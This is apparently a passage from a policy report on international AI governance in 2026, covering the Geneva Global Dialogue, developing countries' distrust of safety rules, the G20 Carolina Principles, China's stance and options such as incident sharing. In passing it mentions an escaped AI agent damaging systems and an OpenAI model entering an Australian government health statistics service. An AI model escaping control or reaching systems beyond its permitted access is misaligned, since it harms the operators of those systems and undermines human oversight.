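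Unlike the talks on autonomous weapons, the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, does not require governments to agree on a text. Its chairs summarise the discussion instead, so no delegation can block the outcome, but the meeting cannot adopt a prohibition. Diplomats from small countries can hear what 192 other governments think before anyone asks for a commitment.

### Why developing countries were wary of AI safety

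According to Dwan, Western governments and campaign groups first approached AI mainly as a human rights issue, while many developing countries wanted to discuss development. The 2007–2008 financial crisis and then COVID-19 had set these countries back, and they saw AI as a way to catch up. They asked about access, training and inclusion, which helps explain why some distrusted the AI safety proposals for the Global Digital Compact.

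Their comparison with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is easy to understand. The treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and barred every other member from having them. In return, it promised the other members help with peaceful nuclear technology, but after India's nuclear test in 1974 the main suppliers restricted their exports.

A badly designed red line on AI could have a similar effect. Suppose governments prohibited anyone from training a powerful model without a safety case that cost $50 million to prepare (an invented figure). A large American company could pay this easily but a start-up in Nairobi could not, so the same rule would stop only the start-up from building such models. A Kenyan diplomat could understand the word "safety" and still oppose the rule for that reason.

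Speaking after the setback to the autonomous weapons talks in November 2026, Dwan saw a growing consensus that governments need to talk about AI safety and managing risk, and called this development very new.

The Call for Control gives this view some support. Kenya and South Africa signed it, and it links safety to access by calling for oversight "without widening the gap between countries". Recent incidents may also have mattered, since an escaped AI agent can damage systems in countries that have never built a powerful model. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. Singapore is rich, but his reason applies just as well to poorer countries.

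Still, there are only two signatures from Africa's 54 countries. The new support may also depend on rich countries delivering the expertise and trusted evaluation that the Call promises. If they send only inspectors, the old suspicion will probably return.

### The Carolina Principles and the American objection

Three weeks before the Call, the United States secured G20 support for a very different text, the Carolina Principles. Ministers agreed to them on 2 September in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that China and Russia backed the principles and that leaders are due to adopt them formally at the Miami summit in December.

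*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) contains 24 aims and no prohibitions. It refers throughout to "emerging technologies" and never mentions AI. Ministers aim to apply existing sector rules where appropriate, limit new rules to gaps in those rules, and consider what people lose when a technology arrives late or not at all. They ask members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing these technologies, while allowing for international discussions.

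Business Standard reported that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the adopted text has no such clause. The text also leaves room for new rules. A government could argue that self-replication is a "novel consideration" that existing law does not address, and prohibit it without departing from the principles.

The text has no list of signatories and refers only to the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). But the G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and Trump had announced in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the summit.

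Kratsios, the White House science adviser, co-hosted the meeting and set out to persuade the G20 to take a hands-off approach, according to prepared remarks that Reuters saw and GDN Online reported. In September 2025 he had told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In Chapel Hill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. Whether that is wise depends on whether a later law could still stop the harm, as with Collingridge's dilemma.

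The American government wants some safety measures. On 29 September six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and reports to a board committee. These promises resemble the Call's first request, which foreign leaders had made eight days earlier. The Accord even says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* noted, although Trump had recently called claims about the dangers of AI a "hoax". The American government and the Call's signatories therefore agree more on what companies should do than on whether an international body should check that they do it.

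### China's position

On paper, China supports much of what the Call's signatories want. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern it. It also stresses national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), but the United States refused to.

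The Call's wording on a UN institution therefore does not easily explain China's absence. China is more likely to object to independent evaluators having access to Chinese models. Beijing also distrusts the motives behind Western safety rules. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models, according to Business Standard.

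The United States and China both appeal to sovereignty, which helps explain how they could endorse the same principles in North Carolina. The United States mainly wants to keep the UN from regulating American companies. China can expect support from many developing countries at the UN and is more willing to give it a role, but it does not want other governments to decide which Chinese systems are acceptable.

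### What other governments can do on their own

Market rules are the most promising option. The EU can ban a practice and fine American or Chinese companies that sell offending products there, without asking the American or Chinese government. A company can avoid the fine by leaving the European market, but that is expensive. Market rules work well for products on public sale, such as chatbots that pass as human, but they cannot cover nuclear command systems or models that companies keep for their own use.

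Governments can also seek promises directly from companies. France did this with the Paris Call, which the French developer Mistral signed alongside the American companies, according to Stanciuc. But a company's home government can overrule it. The US government had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests, and lifted the block only on 11 October, CNA reported. A similar block could suddenly halt an evaluation system that relied on such access.

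Sharing incident reports is easier. Australia signed the Call, and an OpenAI model had entered one of its government's health statistics services in June. Australian officials could tell the other signatories what happened on Australia's servers without needing anyone's permission. They would still need OpenAI to explain why the model entered the service, but a few dozen such reports would give governments real cases on which to base categories and thresholds.

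An inspection agency without the United States and China is the least realistic idea. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the United States proposed the IAEA in 1953, and the Soviet Union helped negotiate its statute before the agency began work in 1957. An AI agency that only the Call's signatories joined would have the right to inspect very few of the systems that worry them.

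Britain hopes to bring in the United States and China. On 4 December King Charles III hosted AI executives to launch ten principles published by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), these include the view that red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. The companies helped to draft the principles, but none has formally signed them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to approve a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Both countries will have a seat there, and because the G20 works by consensus, either can block the agreement.
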